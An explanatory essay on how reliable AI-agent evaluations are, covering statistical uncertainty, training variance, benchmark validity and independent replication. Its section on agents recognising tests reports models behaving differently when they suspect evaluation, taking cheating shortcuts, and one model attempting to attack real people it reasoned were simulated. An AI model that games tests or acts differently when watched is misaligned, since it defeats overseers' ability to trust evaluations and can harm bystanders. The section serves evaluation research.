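Repeated attempts at the same task are the most obvious case. If the laboratory ran its new agent ten times on all 500 tasks, it would have 5,000 results, and the usual formula with n = 5,000 would give a standard error of 0.7 points. The correct standard error for tasks of this kind is about 1.6 points, because there are still only 500 tasks. The laboratory should average the ten results for each task and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

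Tasks can also be related to each other. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 50 software projects, ten from each, and an agent that understands a project tends to do well on all ten. If the differences between the two agents have a correlation of 0.1 within a project, the variance of the gain increases by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

so the paired interval widens from ±4.4 to about ±6.0 points. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Miller gives a formula for such clustered standard errors that doesn't need equal groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice as large on a mathematics test that asked each question in several languages.

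The problem seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small.

If an agent learns during the test, its attempts can't be treated as independent observations, because what it learns in one affects the next. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests how well agents learn unfamiliar games over many episodes. It runs three trials, starting the agent afresh each time, and calculates the standard deviation between trials, not between episodes. This gives only three observations of how well the agent learns, even if each trial has fifty episodes.

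### How many test runs are enough?

Before testing, the laboratory can work out how many runs it needs to detect a gain of a given size. The power of a comparison is the chance that it will find a real difference of that size, and researchers often aim for 80%. If each agent's score on the fixed tasks has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and the laboratory wants to detect a gain of δ, each agent needs about

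n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 3 points,

n = 2 × 1.5² × 7.85/3² ≈ 3.9

so the laboratory needs four runs of each agent. With only one run of each, the power is about 29%. The same formula gives nine runs for a gain of two points and 36 for a gain of one, as Bjarnason and colleagues calculated, because halving the gain makes it four times as expensive to detect.

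The formula uses a normal approximation and assumes that the laboratory knows σ. Four total scores would give only a crude estimate of σ. Wang recommends measuring how much the results vary within each task and averaging over the tasks, which uses far more of the data. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the variance of the crude estimate was about 500 times that of the recommended one.

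Four runs are enough for a claim about these 500 tasks. For tasks of the same kind, the laboratory also has to allow for the possibility that the new agent's advantage depends on which tasks it happened to choose. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks n that includes both:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is the variance across tasks in the true difference between the agents, the σ² terms are each agent's variance within a task, and the K terms are the numbers of runs per task. In the paired example, the total variance of the difference was about 0.249 per task. Variance within tasks accounts for 2 × 0.1125 = 0.225 of this, which leaves 0.024 for ω². To detect a gain of 0.03, the laboratory would need to run each agent seven times per task with 500 tasks, or once per task with about 2,170 tasks.

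The figure of seven is less certain than the figure of four, because ω² is a small difference between two larger numbers and the laboratory would need more runs to estimate it. The calculation is still useful for deciding when to add runs. Extra runs help a lot here because most of the variation comes from luck. If the agents had very different strengths, ω² would be larger and the laboratory would do better to add tasks.

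Wang gives a real example from SWE-bench Verified, in which two training runs began from the same partly trained model. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between them. A paired analysis gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each run's results over five successive versions of the model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence that one agent was better than the other.

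### Training the agents again

Even a statistically significant difference between two agents doesn't show that one training method is better than the other, because the training seed alone can cause such a difference. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than random variation in testing would explain.

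The laboratory's announcement has the same weakness. With only one agent per method, even a mixed model could not separate the method's effect from luck in training.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) contains some of the few measurements of how much an agent varies when its training is repeated. Sahu and Pandey studied Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots, on imitations of real sites, and found that it made a characteristic mistake on each site. On a copy of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, it would place the correct order and then keep clicking. Sahu and Pandey trained the model to take the right action at such moments and measured how often it did so on screens from new attempts.

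For three of the mistakes, they collected three separate batches of training data and used eight seeds with each batch. They then estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in the success rate. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points.

| Action to learn | Training data | Training seed | Unexplained differences between runs | Screens tested | Repeated evaluation |
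|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing the order | 10 | 7 | 18 | 12 | about 0 |
| Click the correct form field | 10 | 6.5 | 13 | 13 | about 0 |
| Click a search filter | 26 | 12 | 22 | 10 | about 0 |

The training seed accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in any of the cases. For the search filter, the most difficult case, the batch of training data accounted for 48%, and much of the rest came from neither the data nor the seed. In a related experiment, the same training configuration gave a success rate of 5% the first time and 86% the second. A laboratory that changes only the seed could therefore miss most of the variation between training runs.

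The zero for repeated evaluation is consistent with the variation on SWE-bench Verified, because Sahu and Pandey measured single actions on stored screens, where a small difference couldn't grow over many steps. They did see large swings when they first tested complete tasks. Two identical tests gave five successes out of five and then none out of five. The swings ended when they stopped the server from reloading the model before each attempt.

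The researchers withdrew two of their own claims after repeating the training. They had first found that the success rate rose from 47% to 82% as they increased the number of training examples from four to 16. When they used three different draws of training data, the average success rate no longer rose steadily. They had also concluded that training could not teach the agent to click the search filter, after the agent failed on all 14 screens. Five new training runs gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% on new screens, so the earlier failure probably came from an unlucky training run.

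These results also suggest that an average and a standard deviation can be a poor summary. Ten trainings on the search filter seemed to fall into two groups, about 40% with success rates near 9% and 60% with rates near 80%. The evidence for two groups is only moderate (p = 0.07), but if they exist, few of the agents perform close to the average.

The study gives strong reason to be cautious about results from a single training run, but its numbers may not apply to other agents because Sahu and Pandey measured the variance components on one model, with 9 to 34 test screens for each mistake. The training method and analysis software are open, so another team could apply the same analysis to its own agents. It could not repeat the original experiment, because the imitation websites and the system that trained and ran the model are proprietary.

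### How many trainings would the laboratory need?

The formula for test runs also works for training runs if σ is the standard deviation across separately trained agents. This table gives the number of repetitions each method needs for 80% power.

| Standard deviation | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 points | 63 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 points | 393 | 44 | 16 |

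Suppose agents trained by the same method differ by 5 points. If the laboratory knew each agent's average score exactly, it would need to train about 44 agents per method, or 88 in total, to detect a three-point gain on its fixed set of tasks. Testing each agent only once would raise the number to 48 per method, so more test runs would hardly reduce the training needed.

If each method is trained only once, a method that is really three points better would look worse about one time in three. Sahu and Pandey examined a published gain of 7.7 points on a test of phone agents. They estimated that if the result varied as much as their most difficult cases, a single comparison would favor the worse method 33–44% of the time. They didn't measure how much the result varied, so their estimate is a reason to repeat such experiments but not evidence that the published gain is wrong.

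The laboratory doesn't know its own standard deviation, and a small pilot study would give only a rough estimate. Three trainings per method might suggest 5 points, but the true value could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, even if the results follow a bell curve. With five trainings per method and a standard deviation of 5 points, the laboratory could reliably detect only gains of about nine points or more. That might be enough if it hopes for a large improvement. It could test ideas with smaller expected gains on cheaper models, although a gain on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

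*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an AI system that searches for better ways to train spacecraft controllers. The system can try many ideas quickly, which makes it easy to mistake a lucky training run for progress. A separate check therefore measures how much results vary between random seeds. An improvement counts only if it clearly exceeds that variation when the system retrains the controller with new seeds. This is feasible because retraining these controllers many times takes little compute.

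Training a large software-repair agent 88 times may be infeasible. The laboratory could still run its two existing agents several times and report the difference between them with an interval. This would provide evidence about which agent to deploy, but the laboratory should state that it has no estimate of how much agents trained by either method vary.

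## Does a test score predict performance in real use?

Even with a faultless test harness and precise scores for both agents, the invented laboratory wouldn't know whether an agent that solves 34% of the test tasks would fix 34% of its customers' bugs, or whether customers would notice any improvement over the old agent. To find out, it would have to compare the scores with results from real work, as the cooling-plate company had to compare its simulation with fresh measurements.

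Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If an agent passes a software repair test by recalling published repairs, its score reflects memory more than repair skill. A test with high construct validity still lacks external validity if its results don't hold in real use, where tasks, users and conditions differ.

A test that gets the success rate wrong may still rank agents correctly. If customers accepted half of the passing repairs from each agent, the success rates would fall from 31% and 34% to 15.5% and 17%. The new agent would still be ahead, though by half as much. A correct ranking is most of what a laboratory needs to choose between two agents, but a customer deciding how much work to give an agent needs an accurate success rate.

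### What do benchmarks measure?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. The review started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

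| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Chose tasks entirely because the data were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

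Nearly half of the definitions were of something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". These percentages are approximate, because reviewers had to use their judgement. When two of them coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also covers many tests made up only of questions, so it doesn't show how common each fault is among agent tests.

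Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and the first is to define precisely the ability being tested and its parts. For software repair, the parts might include finding the fault, fixing it, leaving other features intact and writing code that the project's programmers can maintain. A laboratory that measures only the first three should state that it did not test whether the code can be maintained.

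The next recommendation is to measure only the intended ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for a model. If the laboratory's agents have to submit repairs in an unusual format, some of the three-point gain could come from better formatting. The laboratory could test formatting separately, or let both agents correct a badly formatted submission.

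Tasks should also represent the work the score is meant to describe. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones. The laboratory could avoid a similar problem by listing last year's customer repairs, grouping them by programming language and size, and drawing some at random from each group. If it reuses an older test instead, it should report that test's known weaknesses and any changes it made.

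Good design makes a test more likely to predict performance in use, but only a comparison with actual use can show that it does.

### Would programmers accept the repairs?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a software project, and merging it means adding it to the project. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge, to review repairs by AI agents.

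The maintainers worked on three of the 12 projects in the test. They reviewed 296 repairs by five models, of which 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each repair.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human repairs, even though all of these had already been merged. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent whose repairs were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 points lower than the agents' automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points lower before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged.

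Some of the rejected repairs didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught those failures. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. This second group shows a gap in construct validity, because the tests check whether code works, while maintainers also care whether it will be easy to maintain.

Test scores can also rank agents in the wrong order. More of Claude Opus 4's repairs passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the share that maintainers also accepted was hardly higher. Most of the progress was a shift from repairs that failed the tests to repairs that passed but had poor code quality. The same could be true of the invented laboratory's gain. If customers accepted 60% of the old agent's 155 passing repairs and 50% of the new agent's 170, the old agent would have 93 accepted repairs and the new one 85.

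METR's study is good evidence that test scores and acceptance can differ greatly, but its numbers may not apply to current agents. The newest model in it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a rejected change. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the problems. The gap may also have been growing by 9.6 points a year, but the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

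Even when a programmer accepts an agent's repair, the agent may not have saved any time. METR tested whether AI saves time in a trial that randomly assigned when open-source developers could use it. It reported in 2025 that the developers were slower with AI, although the best models at the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The result surprised METR and other experts. It is a reason not to predict productivity from a benchmark, but it isn't an estimate of how today's agents affect productivity, because the trial used tools from early 2025.

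### Trying a whole job

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Benchmark designers favour short tasks with small budgets and precise instructions, because a program can grade these cheaply. These tasks may therefore miss an agent's ability to finish a long, messy job when given more time and money.

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) recommends supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks that people examine in detail. In the first experiment, an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. The researchers told Apple a month before publishing the result, because people could use such agents to flood the store with spam.

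The experiment has high external validity in one respect, since the agent had to get a real app into a real store. It provides almost no information about how often an agent would succeed, because even an agent with a 5% success rate could succeed on its first attempt. The approach is best for finding out what has become possible and where an agent gets stuck. The laboratory could learn a lot by following its new agent through five complete customer requests, but it couldn't detect a three-point gain that way.

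### Accuracy and reliability

In real use, instructions vary, tools fail and some mistakes are more serious than others, so a customer needs to know more than how often an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues drew on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to propose 12 measures of reliability, grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main results |
|---|---|---|
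| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, actions and cost | Low for outcomes in all models; agents tended to choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | High for most models with faults and changed formats; much more varied with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence became more realistic on average, but not always better at separating successes from failures |
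| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in the newest models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind |

Each robustness score is an agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its success rate under normal conditions. For example, an agent that solved 34% of its tasks normally and 30% with reworded instructions would score 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88. The score can't go above 1, even if the agent does better with the new wording.

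The two main parts of predictability are calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. But an agent that solves 34% of its tasks could be perfectly calibrated by stating 34% confidence every time, and that wouldn't help anyone decide which repairs to check. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

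The published study covers 15 models released up to mid-2026, updating the Princeton group's preliminary results for 14 models. The earlier version consisted of more than 500 benchmark runs, according to the group's submission *RFC AI Agent Security*. Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so its figures for that measure should not be reused.

The study used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five rewordings of each instruction and a 20% probability of tool faults. Its overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability still lagged behind accuracy in the updated results, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

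The size of the difference depends partly on how the researchers defined and weighted their measures. They used only two sets of tasks, which are a small sample of what agents do, and only one scaffold per test. An AI model judged the safety violations. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their attempts vary more.

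Reliability matters more when an agent works without supervision. A bad repair mainly wastes the programmer's time if a programmer reviews every repair, but without review it goes into the customer's software. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the others could be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. An agent with good discrimination could send its doubtful repairs to a programmer and install only the others.

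The severity of failures also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends testing whether a system can recover. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 failures cost a customer €10 each and the other costs €100,000. The average cost is about €110 per failure, but a test that missed the expensive one would give an average of €10. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, since a rare disaster can go unnoticed in an average.

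### What if the agent recognises the test?

An agent may do well in a test because it behaves differently there than in real use. Much of the evidence for this comes from alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it respects restrictions it could get around.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the model took the test for real work, and they need other evidence that it would behave the same way in use.

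The figure doesn't show that the model was certain, that it behaved differently in 96% of cases, or that it can tell tests from real work. Whether it can tell them apart depends on how often it has the same suspicion in real work. If the rate there were 90%, the suspicion would hardly distinguish the two, but if it were 5%, the model could recognise tests very well. The other 4% of cases may include unexpressed suspicion. The result also comes from one alignment test, so it doesn't show how often a software repair test would raise the same suspicion.

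Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect of test awareness on behaviour. Its reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness made the model behave. Without that estimate, evaluators cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

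Awareness could affect the results in either direction:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. The line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.
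- During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

Hsu and Arnesen's experiment may explain some of these differences. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference to their results, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at the test's purpose, so the two findings are compatible. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

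Removing every sign of a test may be impossible, but evaluators can make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes simulating a new model's release using past user conversations with identifying details removed. This gives the model fewer artificial clues that it is being tested and a more representative mix of requests. The conversations need to be recent, since OpenAI warns that older public ones may miss current failures because people now use AI differently.

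Recognizing a test probably affects how carefully an agent works more than whether it can find a bug, since suspecting a test doesn't give it the skill to repair a program. The agent might run all the project's checks in a test but skip them in a customer's workspace. The laboratory could look for this by comparing how often its agents skip checks on test tasks and on similar customer requests.

### A validation statement for the laboratory

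The laboratory can now replace "34% on our test" with a statement a customer could use. Suppose it tries both agents on customers' repairs and gets these results, which are invented for illustration.

| Part of the statement | What the laboratory reports |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 repairs to Python web applications, drawn at random from those that customers requested between September and November 2026; nobody used them for training or tuning |
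| Conditions | One fixed version of each agent, with the same scaffold and tools, a limit of 100 steps and one attempt per repair |
| Comparison data | Customers' programmers reviewed each repair without knowing its source; they accepted 88 from the old agent and 96 from the new one, and 80 of 100 repairs written by people |
| Range of use | Proposing repairs to similar applications, with a programmer reviewing every change |
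| Outside the range | Unattended use, other programming languages, later versions of the agents and general claims about the training method |

Customers accepted 24% of the new agent's repairs, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 28%. This is a better guide to what they can expect than the benchmark score of 34%. Not all of the gap can fairly be attributed to the agent, because the programmers also rejected a fifth of the repairs written by people.

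Suppose that on 34 tasks only the new agent's repair was accepted, and on 26 only the old agent's. The 95% interval for the new agent's two-point gain would run from −1.8 to 5.8 points, or wider if repairs for the same customer tend to succeed or fail together. If the laboratory had decided beforehand to announce an improvement only when the whole interval was above zero, it couldn't announce one. It would need about 2,900 customer repairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points.

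The statement could still support offering the new agent as an assistant. Before letting it work unattended, the laboratory would need to repeat the tasks, reword the requests, make some of the tools fail, and record how much damage the bad repairs did and whether customers could undo it.

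## Why should independent replication come before a claim of success?

Even if the invented laboratory checked its test harness, repeated its runs and compared both agents on customers' repairs, it would still be the only team that had seen the new training method work. Experimental scientists usually want a second team to reproduce a result before they treat it as established, which is more than the engineering guidelines require.

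### Do the VVUQ standards require a second laboratory?

None of the simulation guidelines covered so far requires independent replication before a claim of success. They call for separate validation data and written records, and Sandia's top scores also require independent review, but a company can do all of this without another laboratory reproducing its result.

That makes sense for the cooling plate, because the company's claim covers one design and the company can check it by measuring a real plate. The laboratory, however, is claiming a gain for agents that other developers will train with their own code, staff and computers. It can't find out whether the gain survives those changes by repeating its own work. This is a reason to adopt a stronger norm from experimental science, although scientists apply that norm less uniformly than people often suppose.

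### Two detectors at one collider

In July 2012, ATLAS and CMS, two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced a new particle that resembled the Higgs boson. Each team had its own detector. Popular Science's *Hello, Higgs Boson* (2012) reports that the detectors use different cooling and detection methods, so they have different errors. The teams also kept their results confidential until the announcement, which made it harder for one to influence the other.

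Physicists measure the strength of such a signal by how many standard deviations, or sigma, it is from what chance would usually produce. Symmetry's *Physicists show strengthened signals of Higgs-like particle in publications* (2012) gives 5.9 sigma for ATLAS, up from 5.0 at the announcement, and 5 sigma for CMS. If there were no new particle, chance would produce a five-sigma signal only about once in 3.5 million tries. Chance was therefore a minor worry, and the second detector mainly guarded against a mistake in the first. The year before, the teams had seen signals of 3.6 and 2.6 sigma and had not claimed a discovery.

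The ATLAS and CMS experiments were not completely independent, since they shared a collider. The two teams worked in parallel, and each had enough evidence for its own paper, as CERN's *ATLAS and CMS publish observations of a new particle* describes. Neither team made a claim and then waited for the other to confirm it.

### How many trials does a new drug need?

In 1962, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to demand "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA took this to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. The developer can sponsor both trials, so the FDA never required a rival or a university to repeat the work.

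The rule also had many exceptions. Since 1997, the law has let the FDA accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results from a related disease. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 on, the most common number of supporting studies was one.

In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for drug approval. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue that scientists now understand much better how drugs work, so a second trial is only one of many ways to make a result credible. A pivotal trial, which is meant to support approval, may cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. They would still ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism were unclear,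 if the outcome were short-term or indirect, or if the first trial had a weakness. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft issued in June, sets out the details. Comments are due by 22 September, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026). Under the draft, a single trial generally needs either strong support from related trials or highly persuasive results of its own. If the first trial shows a large fall in deaths, a second may be unethical, because some patients would have to go without the drug.

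The case for a single trial depends on having other evidence that the drug works, and a laboratory with a new training method often has little, though it could look for some. If the method is meant to teach agents to run a project's tests before they submit a repair, for example, the transcripts should show the new agent doing so more often, and the gain should disappear when the laboratory removes that part of the training. Without such evidence, the FDA's change gives AI developers no reason to trust a single experiment.

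### How likely is a reported success to be true?

Prasad and Makary calculate that requiring two successful trials cuts an ineffective drug's chance of a false success from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Someone reading an announcement wants to know the reverse, which is how likely a drug or training method is to work given that its test succeeded. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that this also depends on what share of the ideas researchers test are correct.

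Suppose developers test 1,000 new training methods, of which 200 (20%) are really better than the old ones. Their tests detect 80% of the real improvements (the power) and wrongly report an improvement for 5% of the other methods (the false-positive rate). The developers therefore report 200 successes, of which 160 are true and 40 are false, so a reported success has an 80% chance of being true.

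In general, if R is the ratio of good ideas to bad ones before testing (here 200/800 = 0.25), 1 − β is the power and α is the false-positive rate,

probability that a success is true = (1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler version that uses odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × power / false-positive rate

With the numbers above, this is 0.25 × 0.80/0.05 = 4, and odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%.

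The false-positive rate is only 5% if the developers decide in advance what they will measure and then report the result whatever it is. Suppose a laboratory compares its agents in seven unrelated ways, for example with different step limits or kinds of task, and announces whichever comparison shows a gain. If the new method is no better, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Real comparisons overlap, so it would take more than seven to reach that rate, but a team can easily try that many over several months.

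At a false-positive rate of 30%, the 800 useless methods produce 240 false successes, so the probability that a reported success is true falls to 160/400, or 40%. Ioannidis's formula gives about 42%, because it assumes that selective choices also lead researchers to report some real improvements that the test would have missed. He expected false findings to be more common in fields with flexible methods. His example was artificial intelligence methods where researchers report only the best results.

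For the invented laboratory, the probability that an announced method is better may not even reach 40%. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points between agents trained by the same method, and 1.5 points between test runs of the same agent. A laboratory that trains and tests one agent per method, and announces any gain of three points or more, would announce about 34% of the methods that are no better and only half of those that are truly three points better. Its announcement would raise the probability that the method is better from 20% to about 27%.

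Some statisticians think the model is too pessimistic. In a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) call the argument partly circular because the model assumes that no study can provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied, under the same title, that the equations work with any significance threshold and that bias limits what a stricter one can achieve.

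As random error shrinks towards zero, the probability that a success is true approaches R/(R + u), where u is the share of would-be failures that a laboratory reports as successes. A false-positive rate of 30% corresponds to a u of about 0.26, which gives a limit of about 49%. A laboratory that chose its results this selectively could therefore run millions of tasks, and a success it reported would still be about as likely to be false as true.

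The model also treats every method as either better or not, a simplification that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) examines. A method might be better by only half a point, which would make the laboratory's announcement hard to call either true or false. A second team should therefore estimate the size of the gain as well as test whether there is one. The first reported gain tends to be too large. With one run of each agent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an observed gain must be at least about 4.2 points to be statistically significant, so a real gain of three points could reach significance only if it were overestimated.

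### What a second laboratory adds

Of the 400 successes reported under selective choices, 160 are true and 240 are false. If another laboratory tries to replicate each one, with a plan fixed in advance, 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%, it confirms 128 of the true successes and 12 of the false ones. A confirmed success is therefore true with a probability of 128/140, or about 91%.

A failed replication also changes the probability that a claimed success is true. Of the claims that fail to replicate, 32 are true and 228 are false, so the probability falls from 40% to about 12%. The size of this drop depends on the second laboratory having enough power. If it ran each agent only once, its power might be about 29%, and a failure would lower the probability only to about 33%.

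Now suppose both laboratories use the same faulty grader, and the fault leads the second laboratory to confirm half of the false successes. It confirms 128 true successes and 120 false ones, so the probability that a confirmed success is true rises only to about 52%. If the fault made it confirm 80% of the false successes, the same as its rate for true ones, the replication would provide no information about which successes are true.

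These results depend on the starting probability of 20%, and nobody knows the actual figure for training methods. The table shows how likely a claimed success is to be true for other starting probabilities.

| Evidence | 5% of methods are better | 20% are better | 50% are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success, planned in advance | 46% | 80% | 94% |
| One success after selective choices | 12% | 40% | 73% |
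| The same, plus a replication that shares the fault | 18% | 52% | 81% |
| The same, plus a sound replication | 69% | 91% | 98% |

Replication adds most when good ideas are rare or when the first team had many choices. For the same reason, the FDA's draft guidance warns that one trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when a drug seemed unlikely to work in the first place.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's model to several studies of the same question. Suppose there is one real effect for every ten false leads, and ten teams with 80% power each test the same idea. If readers know only that at least one team succeeded, the probability that the effect is real is about 20%, rising to about 90% if at least three succeeded. The calculation assumes that teams also report their failures, because three published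 successes mean much less if 50 other teams failed and didn't report it.

Genetics shows how unreliable a field's findings can be before they are replicated. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six held up consistently. The survey is a poor guide to how many AI results would survive replication, because links between genes and diseases are very different from training methods. There is some direct evidence on AI results.

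### What makes a replication independent?

The difference between 91% and 52% depends on what the two teams share. Teams can be independent in some respects and not in others.

| What the teams share | How it can reproduce a false success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | They make the same unwritten choices | A former employee of the laboratory tunes only the new method |
| Money | They want the same answer | The laboratory pays for the replication and can block its publication |
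| Code | They repeat the same bug | The shared training code gives the new method extra examples |
| Data | They depend on the same lucky or leaked tasks | Both teams' training data contain the published repairs |
| Grader | They accept the same bad work | The tests pass repairs that break other features |

A replication by a separate team can still share an error with the original study. If the team writes its own training code but runs its agents on the same 500 tasks with the same grader, a matching result would rule out a bug in the original training code but not a fault in the grader. Teams that use the same AI model to write their graders may also get similar mistakes, even if they have had no contact.

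Drug regulators have reached a similar conclusion about trial design. The FDA's draft guidance accepts two identical trials but notes that both can suffer from the same bias. Two trials that differ, for example in their patients or outcome measures, may be more persuasive because one hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe three levels of replication for AI in *Replication Markets*. The easiest is to rerun the original code, a harder one is to try the published method on different data, and the strictest is to test the main claim with a different implementation and different data. They also cite a definition under which an outside team works only from the written description of a method. That restriction helps check whether the result comes from the method or from some detail of the original team's computers.

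It is often more efficient for an outside team to reproduce a result with the original materials first and then replace them one at a time. If the team changes the code, the tasks and the grader all at once and finds no gain, it won't know which change was responsible, or whether it implemented the method badly. Henderson and colleagues found that three implementations of the same reinforcement learning algorithm can get very different scores. The team shouldn't call its work an independent replication until it has replaced the parts most likely to be at fault.

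### Cost and delay

Replicating a training method can be very expensive. Detecting a three-point gain might take 88 trained agents, and the second laboratory would have to pay for all of them to check someone else's idea. Liu and colleagues note that people often have little incentive to report such checks, even when they only need to rerun shared code.

Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a company would gain €20 million by adopting a method that works and lose €10 million by adopting one that doesn't. If it relies on a reported success with a 40% chance of being true, its expected gain is

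0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = €2 million

If it first spends €1 million on a sound replication and adopts the method only when that succeeds, the expected gain is

0.4 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 − 1 = €5.1 million

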